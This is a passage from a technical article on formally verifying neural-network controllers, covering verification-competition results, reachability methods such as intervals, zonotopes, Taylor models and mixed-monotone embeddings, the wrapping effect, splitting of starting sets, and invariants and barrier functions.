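| Aircraft taxiing | mixed, with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100 images | convolutional | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 images | convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
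| Small vision transformers | transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Current tools can therefore easily bound the outputs of networks the size of the pendulum controller. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every one of them in about two minutes or less.

The organisers and contributors choose the problems, so these shares do not estimate how often a tool would succeed on a new network. Contributors removed the easiest cases from the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks. Another benchmark, of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, deliberately includes 18 problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the contest, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of that benchmark's 60 problems.

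The tools can also be wrong. The judges counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early-stage tool with a bug in how it reported violations. Not all of these are false proofs, because the counts include claimed violations that lacked a valid example. Rounding also makes results near a boundary less certain. In 2025, the same input sometimes violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another, so an engineer should want a margin well above the rounding error. Both pieces of the pendulum example have such a margin.

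### Transformers and large models

Size alone doesn't explain which networks are hard to verify. The tools handled an image classifier with 138 million parameters but left many problems unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, use attention layers. These layers multiply pairs of values that each depend on the input, and they pass scores through softmax, a function built from exponentials and division. Straight-line bounds fit these operations less tightly than they fit a function with a single bend.

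A tool called ACT is the one exception in the transformer results. It reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. This score doesn't show whether ACT's proofs are correct, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases in which they could find a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools.

Richer shapes can approximate softmax more closely. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) uses zonotopes with added constraints and binary variables, which can represent sets that ordinary zonotopes can't. Existing methods take exponential time to extract bounds from these shapes, so they are impractical for large models.

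Memory is another limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that standard programs keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on a single graphics processor. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 768 numbers and has layers with 3,072 neurons per token. Bounding one such layer by linear functions of the whole input takes about 2.4 million coefficients for each pair of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 2.4 trillion coefficients, or about 9 terabytes, while the largest graphics processor available in the competition has 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over several processors by adapting techniques for training large models.

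*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested the full GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to see whether small changes to its internal representation of a text could change the next token it predicts. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It doubled its computed error margin because a multiplier of 1.5 had produced wrong certificates. With the doubled margin, random sampling and a targeted search found no more wrong certificates. This result is useful evidence, but a multiplier chosen by testing doesn't give a sound bound.

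Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot commands, typically have billions of parameters and use the same attention layers. An engineer can still limit such a model's commands to a fixed range and assume that any command in the range could occur in any state. Everett notes that some earlier methods made this assumption for much smaller controllers and got looser bounds as a result. For a pendulum motor with a limit of 1, the assumed range is −1 to 1 at every angle, which includes commands that push a leaning rod further over.

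## Following the bounds round the control loop

Reachability analysis combines bounds on the network's command with a model of the plant and follows the closed loop one control period at a time. It starts from a set that contains every permitted starting state and repeats four steps:

1. Bound the commands that the network could give for the states in the set.
2. Follow the plant for one control period from every state in the set, with every command in that range held fixed.
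3. Enclose all the resulting states in a new set with a simple shape.
4. Compare the computed sets with the bad set, then continue from the new set.

In one example, the two-neuron controller acts on a frictionless rod that leans between 0.1 and 0.2 radians and moves outward at up to 0.1 radians per second. Interval propagation gives a command between 0.4 and 0.8, which the motor holds for 0.05 seconds. During that time the speed v changes at the rate 2 sin φ − u, where φ is the lean and u the command.

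The second step has to cover infinitely many motions. Programs usually do this in two phases, as Nedialkov and Jackson (2001) describe in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*. In the first phase, the program guesses a box that might contain the motion for the whole period, say leans of 0.09 to 0.21 and speeds of −0.05 to 0.15. Inside that box the acceleration lies between −0.62 and 0.02, so over 0.05 seconds the lean must stay between 0.0975 and 0.2075 and the speed between −0.031 and 0.101. These ranges fit inside the guessed box, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that every motion stays within them. If they did not fit, the program would try a larger box or a shorter step. Because the box covers the whole period, the check also catches a rod that enters the bad set and leaves it again between two readings.

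The second phase narrows the ranges for the end of the period. It expands the motion as a Taylor series in time and uses the first box only to bound the last term. This gives a lean of 0.099 to 0.205 radians and a speed of −0.030 to 0.101.

### Why redrawn boxes grow

Ramon Moore, a founder of interval analysis, noticed in 1965 that boxes can grow even when the true set does not. His example is

x' = y

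y' = −x

Every state circles the origin at the same rate, so a square of starting states turns without changing size. A program that stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes has to draw a larger box around the tilted square. It then continues from the larger box, including the corners that no real motion reaches, and the resulting growth is called the wrapping effect.

Turning a square by an angle θ and boxing it again multiplies its width by cos θ + sin θ, for angles up to 90°. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, work through the case of 45°, where the factor is √2. Eight such steps make a full turn, and a square of width 0.1 ends up in a box of width 1.6. The same formula gives the growth for other steps:

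| Angle between boxes | Growth in one full turn |
|---|---|
| 90° | none |
| 45° | 16-fold |
| 10° | about 199-fold |
| 1° | about 480-fold |
| approaching 0° | e^(2π), about 535-fold |

For a small angle the factor is close to 1 + θ, and the angles add up to 2π, which gives the limit. Shorter steps make the bounds worse here, although they make an ordinary simulation more accurate. Nedialkov and Jackson show that long steps can also be a problem, because the error term of the Taylor series can make the computed widths grow without limit even for a single quantity that decays. By their formula, this happens for y' = −y with the simplest series once the step exceeds 1.24, although an ordinary simulation with the same series is stable up to a step of 2.

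Wrapping can also make a stable system look unstable. Suppose each step turns the state by 45° and shrinks it by a fifth. After eight steps the true set has shrunk to 17% of its original width, while the redrawn box has grown to 268%. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) traces such cases to the minus signs in the matrix that advances the state, because the box widths are multiplied at each step by the same matrix with those signs removed.

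The controlled pendulum turns in much the same way. Near upright, gravity adds about 2φ to v' and the two-neuron network subtracts 4φ, so v' is close to −2φ. If we divide the speed by √2 to put both axes on the same scale, the state circles the origin at about 81° per second. Redrawing a square box every 0.05 seconds then widens it nearly fourfold over the one second that the competition's property covers.

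### Treating the command as independent of the state

The other main source of error appears even with a single variable, where rotation is impossible. An example is the plant x' = x + u with the controller u = −2x, which reads x every 0.1 seconds.

If x starts between −1 and 1, the true range shrinks by about 11% in each period. A program that passes only the range of commands to the plant model treats u as anywhere between −2 and 2, whatever the value of x. It must allow for x = 1 with a command of 2, which the controller gives only at x = −1, so the computed range grows by 32% in each period. After ten periods it reaches about ±15.5, while the true range is ±0.33.

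This error was already present in the pendulum's first step. The controller pushes the rod back more strongly than gravity pulls it outward at every lean from 0.1 to 0.2 radians, and the true acceleration at the reading is between −0.40 and −0.20. But the calculation paired the weak command for a lean of 0.1 with the stronger gravity at 0.2, so its bounds allowed an acceleration slightly above zero, which would mean that some rods speed up outward.

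### Shapes that keep more information

One remedy for wrapping is to let the box turn with the motion. A slanted box, or parallelepiped, follows a linear system exactly except for the small errors of each step. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, explain that this works well only if the motion stretches or shrinks all directions at the same rate. Otherwise the box becomes a thin needle, and widening it to enclose even a small error, while keeping its proportions, makes it much longer.

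Rudolf Lohner avoided needle-shaped boxes by keeping the sides at right angles and aligning the box with the longest edge of the moving set. Zhang and Yap tested Lohner's method and plain-box propagation on Moore's example, covering the turning square with many small boxes to a fixed tolerance. They needed 85 boxes at each of nine moments in the turn with Lohner's method, but the number kept rising with plain-box propagation.

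No box, even a rotated or slanted one, fits a curved set closely. For example, if x stays constant while y' = x², states that start on the line from x = −1 to x = 1 with y = 0 form the arc y = x² after one unit of time. Any convex shape that contains both ends of the arc also contains their midpoint, (0, 1), which differs from every point on the arc by at least 0.618 in one coordinate. Zhang and Yap needed 213 small boxes to cover the arc at a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 at 0.02.

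A Taylor model can follow the arc because it records the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval for the error. For Moore's example with x starting at 1 + a and y at b, where a and b are between −0.05 and 0.05, the polynomial part is

x = (1 + a) cos t + b sin t

After a full turn this is 1 + a again, so its range has the same width as at the start.

Neher and colleagues work out a nonlinear case, x' = y and y' = x², with x starting at 1 + a and y at −1 + b. After 0.1 units of time, the Taylor model for x is

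x = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + r

where r lies between −0.00005 and 0.00008. This remainder is tiny compared with the starting width of 0.1, but it is still a plain interval, so it suffers from wrapping. In the simplest version of the method it can only grow, and here its width roughly doubles in the next step. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino reduce the problem by enlarging the polynomial's coefficients slightly so that the polynomial absorbs the remainder.

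The closely related polynomial zonotopes extend ordinary zonotopes by also allowing powers and products of the unknowns. The arc is then x = a, y = a². CORA uses this shape for both the plant and the network, so a command can share unknowns with the state that produced it. Each bend in the network adds new unknowns, and a tool must occasionally merge some of them to keep the calculation manageable, which loses part of the connection between command and state.

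The connection can also come from linear bounds on the network. For leans between 0.1 and 0.3 radians, written as 0.2 + 0.1a, the zonotope calculation for the two-neuron network gave

u = 0.775 + 0.3a + e

where e is at most 0.075 in size. The term 0.3a stays linked to the lean and largely offsets the variation in gravity, so the plant model has to treat only e as independent. With a plain range it would have to treat the whole variation from 0.4 to 1 that way. CROWN-Reach, another tool in the competition, inserts linear bounds of this kind into Taylor models of the plant.

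### Splitting the starting set

Cutting the starting set into pieces reduces both errors and works with any shape. In Moore's example, a square of width 0.1 grew to a width of 1.6 in eight steps. If we cut each side into ten, each small box still grows 16-fold, but only from 0.01 to 0.16. The centre of each box moves correctly, so together the hundred boxes span a width of 0.25.

The cost rises steeply with the number of state variables, or dimensions:

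| Pieces per side | 2 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | about 17 million |
| 10 | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If each side is split into ten pieces and each box takes a thousandth of a second, the computation would take a tenth of a second in two dimensions, 17 minutes in six and 32 years in twelve. A standard model of a drone has twelve state variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of turning.

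Tools therefore split selectively, for example only along the directions that affect the result most, or only in boxes where the check returned "unknown". The method in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) chooses when and where to split based on how quickly the computed boxes are shrinking or growing.

Zhang and Yap save one dimension by following only the boundary of the starting set. Two solutions of an ordinary differential equation can't merge, so the boundary of the starting set remains the boundary of the moving set, and the program can fill in the middle afterwards. This argument can fail when the controller holds each command for a fixed period. In the example x' = x + u with u = −2x, a control period of ln 2, about 0.69, would bring every starting state to zero at the same moment. Anyone using the shortcut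 on a closed loop would first have to show that different starting states can't merge.

### One trajectory that bounds all the others

Mixed-monotone analysis returns to boxes but tracks which variables push which others up or down. Kay and Kuipers's four bounding equations for two tanks are an early example. The modern version also handles neural networks and variables that push each other down.

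Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, build it from a decomposition function. For a system with rates of change f(x), this is a function d(p, q) of two states with three properties:

- It never decreases when an entry of p increases.
- It never increases when an entry of q increases.
- It equals f(p) when p and q are the same state.

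The first argument carries the influences that push a rate up, and the second those that push it down. The embedding system then has two equations for each variable, one for each end of its range:

lo_i' = d_i(lo, hi with entry i replaced by lo_i)

hi_i' = d_i(hi, lo with entry i replaced by hi_i)

Here lo and hi are the lists of lower and upper bounds. The replacement is there because the lower equation only has to describe what happens at the lower edge, where the variable equals its lower bound.

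As with the tanks' bounding curves, a true motion can't cross an edge of this box, because each equation uses the worst combination of the other variables. With n variables, a single trajectory of a system of 2n equations bounds every motion from the starting box. Twelve variables need 24 equations, whereas the starting box has 4,096 corners.

Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the effect of a controller with a two-variable plant,

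x' = −2x + y

y' = x − 2y + u

and the controller u = −3x − 3y. Substituting the controller gives y' = −2x − 5y. A larger y pushes x up, and a larger x pushes y down, so the embedding system is

x_lo' = −2x_lo + y_lo

x_hi' = −2x_hi + y_hi

y_lo' = −2x_hi − 5y_lo

y_hi' = −2x_lo − 5y_hi

If both variables start between −1 and 1, the ranges stay centred on zero, and we can follow their half-widths r and s:

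r' = −2r + s

s' = 2r − 5s

The result depends heavily on how much information about the command the calculation uses. A larger x raises y with a coefficient of 1 in the plant's own equation and lowers it with a coefficient of 3 through the controller. Substituting the command's formula before computing the bounds gives a net coefficient of −2, while bounding the two effects separately adds their sizes and gives 4.

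| Information used about the command | Equation for s | Range of x at time 1 | Range of y at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its range over the whole box | s' = 4r + s | ±2.99 | ±11.79 |
| Its range over each edge of the box | s' = 4r − 5s | ±0.37 | ±0.37 |
| Its formula | s' = 2r − 5s | ±0.26 | ±0.15 |
| Exact solution | | ±0.11 | ±0.08 |

Computing the range of the controller's output over the whole box makes a system that settles quickly appear to diverge. Computing the range separately on each edge corrects this, because at the upper edge for y the controller always receives a large y and pushes it back down.

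A neural network has no short formula to substitute, so Jafarpour and colleagues replace it with linear bounds from CROWN. They combine the slopes of these bounds with the plant's slopes before separating positive from negative influences. For a nonlinear plant, they also need ranges for its partial derivatives. If a slope could have either sign, the upper bound allows for the steepest rise and the lower bound for the steepest fall. They applied the method to a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables, far too many for a method that splits every direction.

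*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) presents an earlier form of the method. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) extends the method to another kind of controller by approximating that controller with a neural network and then following one embedding trajectory. A proof about the original controller must also account for the approximation error.

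These embedding systems assume that the command changes continuously with the state. If the motor holds each command for a control period, a state at the upper edge may be receiving a command the network computed elsewhere in the box, so the network's range over that edge is no longer a valid bound. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax, the competition tool based on this method, treats every benchmark as if the network responded continuously. Its proofs therefore apply to a slightly different closed loop from the one with held commands.

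### When the embedding is tight

The bounds are exact when every variable pushes every other variable up or has no effect on it. The lower corner of the starting box then follows the lower equations, and the upper corner follows the upper ones. Both paths are true motions of the system, so no smaller box could contain them. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) proves a version of this result for systems that advance in steps and connects it to a comparison principle that Max Müller published in 1927.

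Some downward influences do no harm. If two variables push each other down, we can reverse the sign of one of them, and both influences become upward. If every influence has a definite sign, this works for a whole system when every loop of influences between different variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, contains an even number of downward ones.

In the two-variable example, y pushes x up and x pushes y down. Reversing the sign of either variable only moves the downward influence to the other equation. Moore's rotation has the same pattern. Its embedding system gives r' = s and s' = r, so a square box grows by a factor of e^(2π) in one turn. This is also the limit of the growth factor as the box is redrawn more and more often.

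A controlled pendulum has this pattern too, since speed increases the lean and the motor must respond to a lean by reducing the speed. The feedback that keeps the rod upright makes the box loose. A water tank does not have this problem because the level affects only its own rate of change, and the embedding system handles a variable's effect on itself exactly.

Jafarpour and colleagues show that the best possible embedding system can still have an error proportional to the width of the starting box. Halving the width may then only halve the error, while each direction split doubles the number of boxes.

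Choosing different variables can do better. In the two-variable example, let

p = 2x + y

q = x + y

Then p' = −3p and q' = −4q. Neither variable affects the other, so their bounds are exact. Since x = p − q and y = 2q − p, bounds on p and q also limit x and y. At time 1 they limit x to ±0.19, which is tighter than the ±0.26 from the original box, but they limit y only to ±0.22, which is looser than the original ±0.15. Both results are sound, so a tool can keep the tighter bound for each variable. By time 2 the new variables give tighter bounds on both x and y, with x limited to ±0.008 compared with ±0.062 from the original box.

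## What current tools verify, and what to change when they fail

ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied the pendulum example, tests reachability tools on complete control loops. In July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues compared four of them (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks, using the same 64-core server. Developers tuned their tools' settings for individual benchmarks, so the results show what experts can achieve, and someone applying the same tool to a new control loop should expect worse results.

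### What the benchmarks cover

The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. When no plant was involved, tools have computed bounds for networks with 138 million parameters. The plants have between two and 12 state variables. The properties cover 0.4 to 40 seconds, and most cover ten seconds or less.

Many of the starting sets are small too. In one benchmark, a controller turns a rigid body such as a satellite, and each of the six state variables starts within a range only 0.01 wide. The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 12 state variables, but only its position and velocity vary at the start, while its angles and rates of turning begin at zero.

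The difficulty of a task depends more on its number of control periods than on its length in seconds, because the tool has to bound the network again in every period. The single pendulum's property covers 20 periods, the quadrotor's 50 and the cart-pole's 500.

### Results in 2026

The benchmarks contain 23 problems, counting each controller and starting case separately. At least one tool proved the property in 14 of them, and tools found violations in seven others. The remaining two, docking a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart, are still open for their full starting sets. Verdicts from immrax can differ from those of the other tools because it assumes the network responds continuously. For example, it reported a violation for the single pendulum, where another tool proved the property.

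The table gives the time each tool took to complete a proof. It leaves out immrax, which reported on only five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
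| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | unknown | no result |

The choice of method can matter a great deal, even on the same problem and computer. The quadrotor has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA proved that it does about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only when every starting range was cut to a hundredth of its original width.

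The two open problems have only four state variables each, so size alone does not explain why they are hard. On the cart-pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle and turning speed must all stay within 0.001 of their targets from eight to ten seconds after the start. CORA proved this only after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps loosen the bounds.

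In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance between them shrinks:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but the limit can't fully explain it, because CORA's computed set of states grew uncontrollably and the limit's shape doesn't affect how fast that set grows.

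The starting set also leaves very little room for error. At the set's nearest corner, the spacecraft is 70 metres away in each of two directions, or 99 metres in a straight line, so the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. The spacecraft may start at 0.28 metres per second in each direction, for an overall speed of 0.396 metres per second. JuliaReach did prove the property when the starting speeds were half as large, which leaves a much wider margin.

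Eight of the 23 problems come from VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The requirement covers every response the pilot might choose, but the tools fixed the response in advance, either to the middle option or to the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Choosing the response that brings them closest each second may not produce the worst sequence, because a different response could change the advice that follows. The three proofs for these problems therefore establish something weaker than the original requirement.

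A complete check looks feasible. With at most three options each second for ten seconds, each starting case has no more than 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. CORA took about 0.12 seconds per sequence, so at that speed it could check every sequence for one starting case in about two hours.

### Progress since 2019

In the competition's first year, three tools attempted five benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) records that NNV had no results for three of the five and ran out of memory on a plant with three variables. Sherlock, another of the tools, took 329 seconds on a car-steering task that three tools solved in 7 to 11 seconds in 2026. According to Manzanas Lopez (2022), the success rate rose from 60% in 2021 to 75% in 2022, when CORA needed 66 minutes for the quadrotor. Developers ran those early tests on their own computers, so hardware may account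 for part of the later gains. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes further speed-ups of up to tenfold.

JuliaReach made progress on spacecraft docking that its verdicts don't show. The verdict was "unknown" in both 2022 and 2026, but the smaller starting set for which it had a proof grew from about four millionths of the full set to a quarter of it.

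The verdicts have hardly changed since 2024. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) found in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that the returning tools together solved only one more problem than the year before, and Sasaki and colleagues found essentially the same verdicts in 2026. The main gain that year was in speed, with JuliaReach verifying the double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40 after its developers reworked some of its code.

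Success rates from different years are hard to compare because the tasks change. In 2022, all four tools found that the single pendulum's controller violated its requirement, and one gave a counterexample in which the rod started at 1.2 radians. The current range of starting angles ends at 1.175 radians, which excludes that counterexample, and three tools now prove that the controller meets the requirement.

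### Finding the cause of an "unknown"

When a tool returns "unknown", simulations help show whether the bounds were too loose or the controller fails. The corners of the starting set are a good place to begin. JuliaReach found violations for an airplane and for one of the double pendulum's two controllers by starting every uncertain variable at its highest value. The double pendulum's starting set has 16 corners and the airplane's has 64, so simulating them all takes little time. Tools reported every violation in the 2026 competition in less than seven seconds, while the longest proof took almost an hour.

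If a tool confirms a violating run with guaranteed bounds, a better proof method will not help, and the engineer has to change the controller or the requirement. The airplane, for example, may move at most 1 unit sideways in two seconds. At the corner where JuliaReach found the violation, the equations of motion give it an initial sideways speed of about 1.27 units per second, so without a correction it would reach that limit in about 0.8 seconds. A stronger controller might prevent this, but the engineer should also ask whether the airplane needs to recover from such a start.

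If the simulated runs stay well behaved while the computed bounds grow very large, the verification method is more likely to be at fault than the controller. This happened when CORA analysed the docking problem. The pattern is not conclusive, because any number of simulations can miss a rare failure. The double pendulum provides stronger evidence that the tool can be the reason for an "unknown" result. CORA returned "unknown" for the "less robust" controller, and two other tools then proved that this controller meets its requirement.

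Plotting the computed range alongside the spread of simulated runs can also show why the range is too wide. If the computed range jumps whenever the controller issues a new command, the bounds on the network are probably too loose. If it widens steadily between commands, the cause is more likely how the tool follows the plant.

Sometimes the computed range stays close to the simulated runs, but the runs themselves pass near the edge of the permitted region, so even tight bounds may cross it. In the car-steering benchmark, simulated runs reach the target region only at the very end of the ten seconds allowed. JuliaReach had to divide the starting set into 21 pieces to prove that every run arrives in time. The proof might be much easier if the requirement allowed another second or the controller drove slightly faster.

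### Splitting, shrinking and shortening

The easiest remedy is to try another tool, since no tool was best on every benchmark. CORA was by far the fastest on the quadrotor, but CROWN-Reach solved the double pendulum problem that CORA could not. Switching takes some work because the competition has no standard file format for describing a whole control loop.

The next change to try is splitting the starting set, which leaves the property unchanged. In one benchmark, a controller steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight. For one of the benchmark's controllers, JuliaReach needed 240 pieces and took 66 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 12 pieces and took 2.9 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that NNV needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds for the single pendulum in 2025, while JuliaReach needed 12 pieces. Tighter bounds reduce the amount of splitting, so improving them may save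 more time than adding processors.

The smaller starting sets that tools could verify give a rough idea of whether splitting would be enough for the full ones:

- **Cart-pole:** CORA succeeded with ranges 40% as wide. Cutting each of the four ranges into three gives 81 pieces, each smaller than the set CORA verified. At 227 seconds each, they would take about five hours.
- **Quadrotor with JuliaReach:** The tool succeeded with ranges a hundredth as wide. Cutting all six uncertain ranges into a hundred gives a trillion pieces. At ten seconds each, they would take about 300,000 years.
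- **Docking with JuliaReach:** The tool succeeded with half the range of speeds in each direction. The rest of the set includes the fast starts that are already close to the speed limit, so the pieces there would probably have to be much smaller.

These estimates assume that every piece is as easy to verify as the middle one, which may be false. Even so, they suggest that a full proof for the cart-pole may be feasible and that JuliaReach needs a better method for the quadrotor. Splitting also produces partial results. If only some pieces pass, the engineer knows which starting states need attention.

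Shrinking the starting set weakens the result. CORA's proof for the cart-pole applies to a real cart only if something else ensures that the cart starts within the smaller set. This is a reasonable assumption for some machines. A person might place the pole nearly upright before switching on the controller, or a simpler controller might bring it there first.

Shortening the horizon weakens the result differently, but often requires no extra computation. If the property only requires the system to avoid bad states, the tool has already proved safety for the time before its computed set first includes one. Proving safety for three seconds instead of five may be enough if a person or another system can then take over, but it is not enough for a machine that runs all day.

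### Dividing the task

A long task may be provable in parts even when a single proof of the whole would fail. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a simulated small racing car. The car drives at 2.4 metres per second along corridors 1.5 metres wide, and its controller receives 21 laser measurements of the distance to the walls.

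Ivanov and colleagues built every track from five kinds of segment: a straight, and turns of 90° and 120° to the left and right. They gave each kind an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. They then proved two things:

- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every exit region fits inside the entry region of every segment that could follow.

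Together, these results cover any sequence of the five segments, however long, although each proof covers only one segment. Straights can have any length above a minimum, so they needed an extra argument. The car may drift from the middle of the corridor, but after making some progress it always returns to a small set of positions and headings.

The car also has to work out which kind of segment it is in. A separate group of networks does this from the laser measurements, and it is sometimes wrong when the car is far from a turn. The proof covers the complete controller, including what happens after these mistakes.

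Dividing the task made the proof possible, but the proof still took a lot of computing time. Ivanov and colleagues split the entry region for each turn into 1,000 pieces, and the average time per piece ranged from 5.8 to 12.2 hours, depending on the turn. The total for all four turns is about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on their 80-core computer if each piece occupied one core. Bounding the networks took only about 5% of the time. Much of the time went to branching, because the tool had to follow both possibilities whenever a laser beam could hit either of two walls.

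A small extra uncertainty accounted for most of the pieces. The controller takes measurements every 0.1 seconds, so the car may already be 0.24 metres into a segment when the controller first responds. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 pieces, and the four turns together took about 210 hours. It helps to look for such uncertainties early when planning a proof, because removing one can save more time than making the network smaller.

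The entry regions are narrow. Ivanov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose one based on simulated runs. It is 8 centimetres wide and allows the heading to vary by about a quarter of a degree to one side and a tenth of a degree to the other. They enlarged it slightly for the proof. A car that starts outside the enlarged region may still drive safely, but the proof does not cover it.

Dividing the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a single network to drive a whole track, but none completed a lap safely, even with 256 neurons in each of two layers. They also trained a smaller network, with 64 neurons per layer, for each angle of right turn, and mirrored its inputs and steering for left turns. Together, these smaller networks worked on every track in the simulations.

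This approach suits tasks with natural stages, such as driving through a building or moving a part from one place to another. It is less useful for balancing a pole, where no stage has a clear end. It also requires the controller to bring the machine into a small region at the end of each stage, which Ivanov and colleagues had to reward during training.

### Retraining the controller

If the bounds remain too loose, the engineer can train a controller that is easier to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks tests this approach on a simulated robot that must avoid an obstacle and be inside a goal region after six seconds. The benchmark provides two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The designers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using individual states. They trained the other on sets of states, so that each adjustment took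 account of every state in a small region.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| NNV (2025 competition) | not verified | 405 s |

Training on sets made the proof about 180 times faster for CORA and six times faster for CROWN-Reach. It also let two tools that had failed complete the proof. The networks are the same size, so the number of neurons can't explain the difference. Training on sets probably helps because it discourages a network from giving very different commands in neighbouring states, which keeps the computed bounds narrow.

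The improvement appears with four tools that use different methods, so it is probably not specific to one of them. But the benchmark has only one task and one network of each kind, and the size of the gain could be very different for other tasks and networks. The competition also measures only whether the robot meets the requirement. A smoother controller might take a longer route or use more energy, and an engineer would need to check both separately.

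Training can also use the bounds on the whole control loop. With immrax, a training program can calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the computed bounds, then adjust the weights to tighten those bounds while the network learns its task.

Retraining is usually the remedy that takes the most work, because a new network needs new tests and new proofs, even if it is described as "robust". For example, the double pendulum's "more robust" controller has to keep every angle and turning speed between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, but it fails within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. The "less robust" controller meets a different requirement, which is to keep them between −1.7 and 2 for a full second.

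## Proving safety without a time limit

The racing-car proof has no time limit because every segment of track ends in a region from which the car can safely drive the next one. An invariant applies the same idea to every moment of the motion. Methods that compute bounds forward in time rarely prove safety without a time limit, because the computed set of states usually keeps growing instead of fitting inside an earlier one. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, attributes the time limits of current closed-loop tools to errors that compound from step to step.

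### Invariants, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

In symbols, a set C of states is an invariant if

x(0) in C implies x(t) in C for every t ≥ 0

An invariant is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. It proves safety if it contains all the permitted starting states and no unsafe ones. A continuous motion can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, so an engineer can check the direction of motion there instead of following motions through time. In the water tank, the water rises at 650 litres and falls at 750, and checking those two directions is enough to show that the levels from 650 to 750 litres form an invariant.

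With more variables, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and a barrier function h(x) describes it. The function is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, and it must satisfy three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state
- h(x) < 0 at every bad state
- h'(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

Here h' is the rate at which h changes as the closed-loop system moves. For smooth equations of motion, these conditions are sufficient provided the slope of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary. The tank's barrier function could be h = (x − 650)(750 − x). Its rate of change is 100x' at 650 litres and −100x' at 750 litres, and both are positive.

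Many tools check a stronger condition, h' + αh ≥ 0 throughout the set, where α is a positive constant. This lets h fall, but at a rate of at most αh, which shrinks as h approaches zero.

If the model advances in steps, the state can jump over the boundary without touching it. The third condition then becomes "if h(x) ≥ 0, then h is still at least 0 one step later", and a verifier has to check it over the whole region.

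A Lyapunov function V also shows that the system settles. It is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and its rate of change V' is negative everywhere except at the target. The pendulum's energy function meets a slightly weaker condition, V' ≤ 0. If the states with V ≤ c form a bounded set inside the region where the conditions hold, that set is an invariant, and h = c − V is a barrier function for it. Proving that the system settles takes more work than proving safety, because V' must have the right sign throughout a region, not just along its edge.

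### A car approaching an obstacle

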